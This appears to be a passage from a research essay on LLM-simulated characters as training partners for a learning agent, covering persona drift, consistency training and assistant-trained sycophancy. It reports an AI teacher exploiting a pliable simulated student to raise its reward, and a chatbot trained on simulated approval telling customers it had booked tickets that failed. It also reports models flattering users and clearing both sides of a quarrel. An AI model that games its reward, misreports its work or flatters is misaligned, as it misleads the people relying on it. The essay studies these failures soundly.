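| A collection matched to American demographics | 51.5% |
| A program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to maximise variety | 54.1% |
| The program found by the search | 62.9% |

Almost all of the winning program's characters (98%) fell within the range of real people, so the extra variety did not come from impossible personalities. More than a third of the human range was still missing.

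Most of this evidence concerns questionnaire answers, but Paglieri and colleagues also had characters react to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car. Characters from the ordinary methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some from the winning program were openly frustrated. A learner needs this kind of difference, but the evidence for it comes mainly from reading the replies, with no human replies for comparison. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses a similar search but scores the results against real conversations.

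The program is designed to produce a wide range of characters, so unusual people are more common in its towns than in real life. This could help a learner. If a type of person who makes up 0.1% of the population is instead one in 20 neighbours, the learner meets that type about 50 times in 1,000 encounters rather than once. But the learner may come to expect such people everywhere, so the developers might restore realistic proportions later in training.

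Adding detail to a persona does not by itself change what the character does. *DeepPersona* (2025) builds very detailed personas and reports that they cover more human attributes and are more unique, but these gains are in the descriptions rather than the characters' behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that random personal facts, such as a pet's name or a favourite meal, usually produced more varied answers than race or gender did. On one measure, this was partly because the characters kept mentioning the facts.

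Life-story interviews are better supported, at least for opinions. In the digital-twin study, the interviews made simulations answer surveys more like the particular people they simulated, but did not make them treat others more like those people did in the economic games.

### When an instruction becomes a caricature

A developer who wants a difficult neighbour can describe the character as irritable. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *RealUserSim* that models tend to overdo such instructions, a problem they call Directive Amplification. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3-70b narrated its own sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset.

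In a customer-service test, Zhu and colleagues compared simulated customers with and without instructions of this kind. The instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score for frustrated words from 2.1% to 16.7% and more than doubled the length of its messages, while GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Both models have since been superseded. The same persona can therefore produce a furious neighbour on one model and a mildly annoyed one on another. A learner trained with the furious neighbour might not recognise distress in someone who goes quiet.

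Their remedy is to pair each instruction with quotations from a real person. A profile might contain an instruction to use "hmm" when hesitating, along with quotations from a particular user that show how strongly to apply it. They made 7,275 such profiles from real chatbot conversations and tested them on 600, after removing any quotation that came from the conversation under test. A judge model assessed whether the simulated user matched the real one on five counts. The overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

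One of the five was technical knowledge, which matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four, which cover temperament, language, pacing and how people share information, the average rose from about 7% to 33%. This is a large gain from a very low start, and it is mostly in manner, though manner can affect the outcome. A terse customer left out a detail, and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two. A hesitant customer agreed at once to a cancellation that the script required it to resist, so its behavior varied, but not in the way the developer had asked for.

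### Mixing models and changing how they answer

Running the residents on different models may not make them differ much, because models from different companies often behave alike. In Mehri and colleagues' comparisons, 30% of simulator pairs had a divergence below 0.10, far lower than the divergence between any simulator and real users. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 brought the range of behaviour closer to that of real people, closing about 9% of the remaining gap on coding and less than 2% on writing. Mixing two models that already behaved alike didn't help.

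Rewording the request is easier but has less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that asked for originality or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor. The embeddings spread out considerably and the most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options and varied the wording of survey questions, which brought the simulated population 21% closer to the real one. In a town, this would make the totals look better, but whether Ruth lends or refuses would depend on which option the program listed first, not on anything in her character that the learner could learn.

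A more promising method relies on models' ability to describe proportions they fail to produce. The program prompts the model for several things Ruth might do, with a probability for each, instead of a single action, and then samples one itself. In Jang and colleagues' tests on the artificial choices, requesting a description reduced the error from 52% to 3%. On real survey questions, a single request for the whole population's answers had an error of 22%, compared with 46% when GPT-4o answered as 100 separate people. Concordia's replaceable acting component would make this method easy to try.

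To make the characters differ from one another, the program should draw once, when it creates each character, and write the result into the persona. If it draws again at every request, all the neighbours become equally unpredictable, as in the town where everyone lends half the time. Jang and colleagues tested survey answers and artificial choices, so it is an open question whether this works for behaviour in a town.

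### Training on human data

Fine-tuned simulators learn from what real people wrote, so one might expect them to reproduce human variety directly. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b, a small model, had the most realistic range of behaviour on writing tasks. Its biggest advantages were in communication style and the kinds of conversational move it made, so the gain went beyond wording. But its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which probably inflated its results, and it did worse on coding than the best prompted models.

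*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares prompted and trained simulators on simpler features. Real users averaged 4.3 turns per conversation. Prompted simulators with a persona and a goal averaged 7.9, and one kind of simulator trained on real conversations averaged 3.6. A prompted simulator instructed to limit length averaged 4.5, nearly the human average, but it didn't reproduce the very long messages people occasionally write. Its longest message in a conversation averaged 160 words, against 252 for people.

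Training a model on human data can make its characters more alike. In the economic games, the model trained on the digital-twin participants' own responses had lower error than the prompted simulations, but it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Developers who looked only at error would have chosen the model with the least varied characters, so they need to measure the variation between characters separately.

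## Whether a character stays the same person over time

A learner can use the differences between neighbours only if each neighbour stays recognisably the same from one day to the next. If Ruth is generous on Monday and stingy on Tuesday for no reason, what the learner found out about her on Monday doesn't help it on Tuesday.

A character can be consistent with its persona, its past, or its stated attitudes. If Ruth's persona makes her careful with money, she should stay careful. If she lent Dan 30 dollars on Monday, she shouldn't claim on Friday that she has never met him. If she says she no longer trusts him, she should stop lending to him. A character can be consistent in one of these ways but not another. For example, if Ruth becomes reckless with money and stays that way, she contradicts her persona but not her recent past.

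Trust, grudges and friendship need all of this, because they carry the consequences of one encounter into the next. Suppose that stealing from Ruth is worth 2 points to the learner. From the next day on, she withholds a daily favour worth 1 point for as long as she holds the theft against it. If she loses her grievance each night with probability $q$, the learner can expect to miss

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^n=\frac{1-q}{q}$$

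favours. When $q$ is 0.1, the theft costs nine favours and is a bad bargain. When $q$ is 0.5, it costs one favour and pays. The switch comes at one third. These numbers are invented, but in both cases Ruth could react to the theft itself exactly as a person would, so a test of her first reaction would miss the difference.

### How a persona wears off

Characters tend to lose their personas as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They chose ADHD because psychologists already have a questionnaire for observers to rate its symptoms. Judge models used it to score each stretch of the conversation from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

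Over a long conversation, a model playing a character can drift back toward the ordinary assistant. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and a vampire, in conversations of over 100 rounds. The models' answers to personality questions moved away from the character's traits and toward the answers the same models gave with no persona. This happened more in conversations about tasks, such as recipes and travel plans, than in conversations about the character. Even the longest conversations took up no more than about three quarters of the text the models could process, so the drift was not caused by exceeding that limit.

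One proposed cause of drift is that the persona description, which comes first, loses influence as more text follows it, and the manner learned in assistant training takes over. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode its training reinforced most. This would matter in a simulated town, where the characters talk mainly to each other.

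Reminders help for a short time. When Leins and colleagues repeated the full persona at intervals, the decline slowed by 35–38%, while a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22–27%. Scores held roughly steady in stretches where the persona had just reappeared and fell by about five points in the others. The best method used a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and write a specific correction. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average still ended at 18.9, mostly because it had dropped before the first correction.

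Smallville and Concordia should suffer less from this kind of fading, because their programs assemble a new prompt for each action instead of letting one conversation grow. But they depend on the memory search. If it misses Monday's quarrel, Ruth may keep her persona and still not remember the quarrel.

Some apparent drift may also occur because the conversation has changed topic. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, replaced the friend's open-ended questions with set ones about lectures, group work and homework, and the decline shrank by up to 97%. The model could evidently still play the student when the topic called for it. A real student with ADHD doesn't show it in every exchange either, so a falling score doesn't always mean that the model has failed to stay in character.

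### Saying one thing and doing another

Asking Ruth about herself is a poor way for a developer to test whether she is still the same character. In an earlier experiment with seven models, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had characters fill in an ADHD questionnaire about themselves at three points in a conversation, while judge models rated how they behaved. Characters with strong symptoms went on describing themselves correctly but acted the part less and less. Their self-reported score rose by 0.2 on a 36-point scale, while the rating of their behaviour fell by 3.5.

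*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between how models say characters will behave and how they play them. It used a trust game in which a player has 10 dollars and may send some to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Three models, all now outdated, predicted how traits such as age or openness affect trust, then played 50 people who differed in those traits. The typical correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Putting the model's own predictions into the prompt raised this to 0.8 and 1.0 for two Llama models but lowered it to zero for Gemma 2.

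When the characters forecast their own choices over several rounds, their errors mostly grew the further ahead they predicted. People mispredict themselves too, and Mannekote and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the characters differ from people in this respect.

A character can also keep its voice while abandoning its position. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on sample answers from historical characters such as Darwin. They had each character assert a false belief common in its time, for instance that light travels through an invisible ether, and then objected that many experts disagree. The characters stood by these false claims only 14% of the time, often giving way while still speaking in character. They stood by true claims 65% of the time, so they were not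 conceding everything.

Sturgeon and colleagues also measured the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These barely shifted toward representing the false claims as true. More thorough training raised the defence rate to 62%. In this training, the model first learned to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then learned from the character's descriptions of itself. If Ruth's grievance is as shallow as the first Darwin's belief in the ether, a learner could talk her out of it with one sentence.

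### The assistant inside the character

Researchers have begun to find what makes a model playing a character return to its ordinary assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave a direction along which they could measure how assistant-like a model is at any moment. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, models took on roles more fully. One model that had introduced itself as a language model claimed to come from São Paulo after this change. Pushing much further often produced mystical, theatrical speech.

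Lu and colleagues worried about chatbots drifting away from the assistant persona, the reverse of a character drifting toward it. This happened in conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature. How close a model stayed to the assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and practical questions kept it close. If this holds for characters, a learner that asks Ruth how to bake bread may get the assistant's answer instead of Ruth's.

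To hold chatbots in place, Lu and colleagues set a floor under how assistant-like the activations could become. They note that the same method can set a ceiling, which is what a character would need:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\max(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0).$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $v$ for the assistant direction (scaled to length 1) and $\tau$ for the limit. The product $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point toward the assistant, and the formula removes any excess over $\tau$. They tested only the floor, not this ceiling. A ceiling might stop Ruth from turning into the assistant, but it would not make her careful with money, because the direction contains nothing specific to Ruth.

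Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that a model keeps part of its assistant persona when it plays other characters. They split the activations of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, into thousands of features and worked out what many of them do by turning them up or down. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies when the model played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. In stories the model wrote about invented people, features of this kind were almost always inactive. They confirmed the main pattern in a second small model.

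This suggests that developers should ask a model what Ruth does next, as in a story, instead of telling it that it is Ruth. Concordia's prompts already come close to this. Danilov and colleagues did not test whether characters written as part of a story stay in character longer, though this would be easy to test.

### Training a character to be consistent

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to solve this problem through training. Their characters were a stranger getting to know somebody online, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Each role had caused problems before. Simulated patients with depression tended to recover after a few turns. Simulated students could be talked into whichever learning style was easiest to teach, and an AI teacher in training had exploited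 this to raise its reward.

They measured consistency in three ways, all of which rely on a judge model $J$ that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if not. For a persona $P$ and a character's lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$, *prompt-to-line* consistency is the share of lines that fit the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t).$$

*Line-to-line* consistency compares each line with everything the character said before. The minimum means that a single contradiction is enough for a line to fail:

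$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t).$$

For *question-and-answer* consistency, the judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions about the persona. After each line, the character answers them, and its answers $\hat a_{t,k}$ are compared with the correct ones $a_k$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k}).$$

None of the three measures whether a character acts on what it says, since the characters only talk.

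Line-to-line consistency can be misleading by itself. One character, Ethan, was supposed to be a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery. In his first line he said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue, and he then described a cliff rescue. His lines agreed with each other but not with his persona. In longer conversations, two of the models became less faithful to their personas while their line-to-line consistency scores rose.

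Abdulhai and colleagues therefore used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for reinforcement learning. Before this step, they trained the model, Llama-3.1-8B (since superseded), to imitate simulated dialogues.

| Role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger in a chat | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

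The scores rose by 58.5%, 20.6% and 37.6%, and the number of lines that didn't fit the persona fell by 95%, 97% and 72%. Imitation alone produced nearly all of the improvement for the stranger, while the student and the patient needed the reinforcement learning. The patient remained the hardest role even after training, and its score fell from 0.953 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.877 in conversations of 60. Two larger models without this training scored above 0.94 as strangers and students but only 0.64 and 0.46 as patients. Unhappy characters seem to be the hardest for these models to keep consistent, which matters because a learner needs some unhappy neighbours.

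*Point of Order* (2025) found a smaller benefit in simulated civic debates. It measured how easily each line could be matched to its speaker and how much this changed between early and late turns. Fine-tuning reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080.

The main weakness of Abdulhai and colleagues' result is that one model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. The model agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, somewhat more often than the raters agreed with each other. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that human raters found the trained characters more consistent. But for the prompt-to-line score, the model scored each line without the conversation that led to it.

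One character, Henry, is a therapy patient and construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes. After the therapist patiently asked him several questions, he admitted he was afraid people would find out he was less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marked the line as inconsistent with his persona, although a therapist would probably consider it progress.

### More uniform than any person

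Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. A character trained this way could become more uniform than any real person. Another judge model rated the trained characters' conversations and gave the patients only 40% for adaptivity, against 72% for the strangers, but there is no rating from before the training for comparison.

Real people give some idea of how much a character's choices should vary. Participants in the digital-twin study changed their choices in the economic games within two weeks, so a character that made the same choice every time would be more consistent than they were.

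Models can become too rigid in how they talk after training, but untrained models can be too changeable in how they describe themselves on questionnaires. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's scores hardly varied when they took a personality test repeatedly, while the models' scores varied a good deal.

The causes of variation matter more to a learner than the amount. People are short-tempered when they are tired and warm up to those who treat them well. A learner can discover that Ruth snaps at everyone while her oven is broken, but it learns nothing if she snaps at random. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that models also fail to form realistic habits or to simulate learning over repeated encounters, so they lack some slower changes too. Developers could give Ruth a Concordia component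 for her mood. They could also show the judge what has happened to her and have it check whether a change has a cause, instead of whether it departs from the persona.

### Wronged on Monday, cordial on Tuesday

Suppose the learner takes 40 dollars from Ruth's till on Monday and apologises when she catches it. On Tuesday she greets it warmly. She may have forgiven the theft, or the program may have failed to retrieve the record of it. It's also possible that the theft is in her prompt but doesn't affect her behaviour, because the model has drifted from her character into its usual assistant manner.

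Her greeting is the same in each case, but developers can restore the town to Tuesday morning, change one thing and run the scene again, which nobody can do with a person. Since the model samples its replies, they would need to repeat each version a few dozen times and compare how often she is cordial.

| Change to Ruth's prompt on Tuesday | If she forgave | If she forgot | If she drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
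| Make sure the theft is in it | Still cordial | Colder | Still cordial |
| Remove the apology | Colder | Still cordial | Still cordial |
| Repeat her persona just before she replies | Still cordial | Still cordial | Colder |

The table assumes that Ruth forgave because of the apology and that only one thing went wrong. If the theft is missing and she has also drifted, the developers will need to make both repairs. If she stays cordial whatever they change, the model may never have been playing Ruth.

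She might also be hiding her resentment, as people who serve customers often do. She could greet the learner warmly without having forgiven it, so a better test is whether she will lend the learner money or leave it alone with the till. Somebody who has forgiven a theft may still count the cash afterwards, and would probably be angrier about a second one. Asking her how she feels would reveal little, because characters can still describe themselves well after they have stopped acting the part.

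The learner can't run any of these experiments, and Ruth smiles at it on Tuesday in every case. Over many such weeks, though, what it learns would depend on why she smiles. If Ruth forgives those who apologise, it will learn to apologise. If she forgets overnight, it will learn that it only has to wait until morning, and if her character drifts, that it only has to keep her talking.

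## How assistant training makes the characters agreeable

Even if Ruth remembers the theft and stays in character, she may let it pass, because most characters run on models that companies have trained to be helpful. It is tempting to call such characters "too nice", but that covers four different things:

- *Politeness* is a matter of manner. Ruth says she is terribly sorry, whatever she does next.
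- *Cooperativeness* is a willingness to benefit others at some cost to oneself. Ruth lends the learner money.
- *Sycophancy* is agreement or flattery regardless of merit. Ruth tells the learner it was right to take the 40 dollars.
- *Lack of resistance* is a failure to refuse, punish, leave or bear a grudge. Ruth leaves the learner alone with the till the next morning.

People are often polite and cooperative but still resist bad treatment. A good shopkeeper, for example, bans thieves. Politeness does a learner little harm, except that it makes displeasure harder to notice. Lack of resistance is much worse, because it removes the consequences of treating somebody badly.

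### Where the manner comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which 1,604 people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more. A company that trains on such ratings will reward flattery. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined responses to requests for advice, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies that developers use for this kind of training. The preferred replies validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones.

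That gap is small, and sycophancy seems to arise mostly at an earlier stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers published a version from each stage. The table shows two of the paper's measures. Social sycophancy is how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. Giving way is how often it drops a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects.

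| Measure and model | Text prediction only | After example replies | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social sycophancy, SmolLM3 | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| Social sycophancy, OLMo 3 | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social sycophancy, Tülu 3 | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| Giving way, SmolLM3 | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Giving way, OLMo 3 | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Giving way, Tülu 3 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |

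Social sycophancy rises sharply when the model is trained on examples of good replies, and preference training adds little. Raters' preferences may still have contributed to the rise, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of those examples.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each set of training data activated an internal direction associated with agreeing with the user. For every model, the four highest-scoring sets consisted of example replies. Sets involving personas tended to score high, as did sets full of words such as "glad" and "pleased". Some of the data that teaches a model to handle invented people may therefore also teach it to be agreeable.

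Cooperativeness follows fairly directly from training a model to do what it is asked. The characters' lack of resistance probably comes from what the training examples leave out. An assistant has no money or free time to protect, and it seldom has reason to end a conversation because someone cheated it the week before. Companies do train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals are meant to protect the public, whereas Ruth needs to refuse on her own behalf.

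A persona changes only the prompt, so the model keeps the habits it learned in assistant training. Ruth's persona describes her bakery and her caution with money, but probably not how she responds to pressure, so the model falls back on those habits. The learner's words also appear where a user's words normally would. This fits Danilov and colleagues' finding that a model keeps more of its assistant manner when it plays a character than when it writes a story about one.

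### Smallville's obliging residents

Park and colleagues noticed that the characters in Smallville were formal and compliant, and suspected that assistant training was responsible. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended the conversation with "It was good talking to you as always". Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event to the Valentine's party she was organising. Neither suited her interests, but she rarely said no.

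Isabella also changed, gradually taking on other residents' interests. When asked whether she liked English literature, she replied that she was very interested in it. In a town where everyone is this accommodating, views will converge. For example, if two residents each move a tenth of the way toward the other's opinion whenever they talk, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each time, and 11% of it is left after ten conversations.

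Isabella's drift is only an anecdote, since she is one resident over two days and people influence their friends too. But models do lean heavily toward whatever view they have just heard. When a user described their opinions and then asked a question with two possible answers, the finished models in Yang and colleagues' study chose the answer that matched the user's opinions 92–94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The historical characters in the previous section gave up most of their period's false beliefs after a single objection. A town of such characters could begin with varied personas and lose much of that variety through conversation alone.

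### Agreeing with both sides of a quarrel

The best-known measurements of social sycophancy come from *ELEPHANT*, which compared 11 models, all since superseded, with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the asker's feelings in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the asker's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. Many of the human replies came from internet forums, where strangers are blunter than neighbours are in person, so the gap between a character and a real neighbour is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

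*FIGS* (2026) objects that these measures count warmth as sycophancy. Replies written to score as low as possible on these measures also do well on the *FIGS* test for sycophancy, but most fail its test for an appropriate amount of validation. A developer who trained Ruth to score well on *ELEPHANT* might make her colder without stopping her from lending to thieves.

Another test in *ELEPHANT* avoids the problem by asking models only for a verdict, so warmth cannot affect the result. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 quarrels in which forum users had decided that the person telling the story was not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's side. On average, the models judged both narrators not at fault in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for the Claude and Gemini models and 68% for the worst Llama model. Some of this may be reasonable, since a retelling can make a wrongdoer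 sound more sympathetic, but that seems unlikely to explain why the rates differ so much between models.

These models were giving advice as assistants and had not been asked to play a neighbour. If the habit carries over to characters, Ruth could hear about a quarrel between the learner and Dan and tell each of them that they did nothing wrong.

### Games in which kindness costs something

Economic games test cooperativeness and resistance better than conversation does, because a character can claim either trait without acting on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains most by defecting while the other cooperates.

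Early models tended to cooperate more than people do. In a single-round experiment in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a model cooperated 65.4% of the time, compared with 37% for people across many studies. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than published results suggest people are, and they were especially slow to retaliate when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate, which Fontana and colleagues considered closer to human play.

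In newer results, models are not consistently nicer than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small models, and each cooperated at a different rate than people did. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used nine models to repeat a large human experiment in which each player faces several neighbours in a network. Levels of cooperation differed greatly between the models. On a grid of 625 players, the model closest to people cooperated 29.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for people.

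Its players also varied much less than people did, with a standard deviation of 0.069 against 0.170, and they reacted differently to their neighbours' latest moves. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random, the ups and downs in cooperation looked more human, but the reactions still didn't match people's, so the change added noise rather than resistance.

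Public goods games show resistance to free-riders more clearly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so for each token contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. People typically start by giving about half and then give less, partly because they stop subsidising players who contribute little. The models tested, six sizes from the superseded Qwen 2.5 family, kept their contributions flat or raised them. They didn't hold back even in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Because they played with copies of themselves, they may have met fewer free-riders and so had less reason to give less.

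*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes cooperation from resistance most clearly. Players could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other, and the study compared models with people from an earlier experiment. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, averaging 18.7 tokens to their 18.3. But the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 for people and between 0 and 0.88 for the models. A developer who checked only the contributions would conclude that these characters were humanlike, but a learner among them would rarely see anybody punished.

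### Selfish neighbours are no substitute

Some models, particularly those trained to reason at length before answering, are less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that such models tended to free-ride. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in six games about cooperation and punishment. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less. The study likens this to people's tendency to give on impulse and become greedier when they calculate.

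The likeness may be real, but a selfish neighbour withholds help from everybody, while a resistant one withholds it from those who have behaved badly. Suppose the learner gains 2 points today by cheating a neighbour, who may do it a favour worth 5 points tomorrow. If the chance of the favour is $c$ after fair treatment and $d$ after cheating, the learner loses $5(c-d)$ points tomorrow on average by cheating, so it still comes out ahead whenever $c-d$ is below 0.4. The numbers in the table are invented.

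| Neighbour | Favour after fair treatment | Favour after cheating | Cost of cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 80% | 20% | 3.00 | No |
| Over-agreeable | 95% | 90% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Selfish | 10% | 5% | 0.25 | Yes |

Over-agreeable and selfish neighbours both teach the learner that its conduct makes no difference to how they treat it. Mixing the two in one town would produce a realistic average level of cooperation, but the learner would still gain by cheating any of them.

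Using models without assistant training would not clearly solve the problem either. As the earlier table shows, they validate users much less but give way more often when somebody objects, perhaps because their first answers were shakier. In Teo's public goods game, their opening contributions were lower than those of their assistant versions by about 12% of the endowment. Their contributions then fell even less from round to round, so they were no more responsive to how others behaved. Ruth would sound less like a receptionist on such a model, but the learner might find it easier to change her mind.

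### Making characters difficult on purpose

Developers can also try to make characters difficult on purpose. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built simulated customers who request services that don't exist, wander off the subject, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. Describing the behaviour in the prompt had little effect. When customers both wandered off the subject and sent half-finished messages, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini, since superseded, completed 87.6% of its booking tasks, compared with 93.5% for ordinary customers.

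Shim and colleagues therefore added separate programs that produce the bad behaviour and insert it into the conversation, and success in the same combined case fell to 76.1%. For the impatient customers, for instance, a program detects failures and delays, and each one makes an outburst more likely. Nine human judges preferred these customers to the prompted ones about 70% of the time. This is evidence only that the simulated customers were believable, because nobody compared them with real difficult customers.

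Practice with difficult simulated customers seems useful. A small model trained only on conversations with cooperative customers succeeded 61.2% of the time when customers wanted something unavailable. Adding difficult customers to the training raised this to 85.7% without reducing success with cooperative ones, though the same simulator was used for both training and testing.

But these rude customers still cooperate. The software makes them hand over every piece of information the agent needs and stops them from leaving early. This is sensible in a test of booking software, because no agent can succeed with a customer who walks out, but in a town it would teach the learner that angry people give you what you want anyway. The anger is also odd, because customers who lose their temper stay cynical for the rest of the conversation, whatever the agent does. Agents apologised far more often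 to impatient customers, which used up the agents' limited number of steps, so a learner would conclude that apologies are a waste of time.

Another approach is to train the simulated person. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, report that language models prompted to play users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one. They trained a simulator to persist until the agent got the answer right. They describe this as matching human behaviour, but they trained the simulator on conversations in which a larger language model played the user. Its persistence may still be helpful, though it imitates that one model's behaviour.

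For a town, a developer would need something closer to a rule with a condition for lifting it. The developer could use Concordia to give Ruth a component that records wrongs done to her, refuses loans while one is outstanding, and clears it after repayment or a convincing apology. Ordinary code could enforce the refusal, so that the learner could not talk her out of it. It would be harder to decide what counts as a wrong and how long Ruth should resent it, and developers would need evidence from people to make those decisions.

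### What the learner would not find out

In an over-agreeable town, the learner could take more than its share, as in the earlier sharing example, and nobody would penalize it. It might still learn to recite that taking is unfair, since the characters know this and will explain it if asked, but it wouldn't experience losing a friend over it.

The learner would also rarely be refused. If a character such as Isabella accepts every suggestion, the learner has no reason to find out whether she wants to hear a Shakespeare reading, and it gets no practice at noticing reluctance before someone refuses outright. People often say no by hesitating or changing the subject, and a learner that has only met characters who agree will probably take hesitation for a yes.

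If Ruth takes the learner's side in every quarrel, the learner can't tell from her approval whether it behaved well. People are vulnerable to flattery even though they have a full set of social instincts and a normal upbringing. In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got the other version, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These adults had years of experience with friends who disagreed with them, whereas a learner raised in the town would have talked only to agreeable characters.

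## What agents learn when a simulated person's approval is the reward

Researchers have trained chatbots on the approval of simulated people, which gives some evidence of what an agent might learn in a town of agreeable characters. One model became much better at comforting people, while another learned to tell customers it had booked tickets when the booking had failed. In all these experiments, approval was a score that a program fed into training, so they don't show whether an innate drive for approval would work differently.

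### A simulated friend's mood as a score

The most hopeful result comes from *RLVER*, in which Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained a small language model to console people. Each simulated person has a persona, a background to the conversation, a goal and a hidden intention. In one example, the hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel that whoever they are talking to is determined to support them. The model being trained sees only what the simulated person writes.

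After every reply, the language model playing the person works out how the reply would make them feel, writes down their private thoughts, and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. It then writes their next message to fit the new mood. The conversation ends when the person has what they came for, when the score reaches 0, or after ten turns. If the last score is $e_T$, the reward for the conversation is

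$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}.$$

Suppose Ruth the baker's oven has broken down, and she secretly wants somebody to admire how she kept the bakery open. Her score starts at 50. The learner recommends a repairman, and it drops to 42. The learner asks how she managed without an oven, and it rises to 60. When the learner tells her that few people would have coped so well, it reaches 85, for a reward of 0.85. Nobody tells the learner what Ruth wanted, but over many such conversations, training will favour curiosity and admiration over repairmen. (These numbers are invented.)

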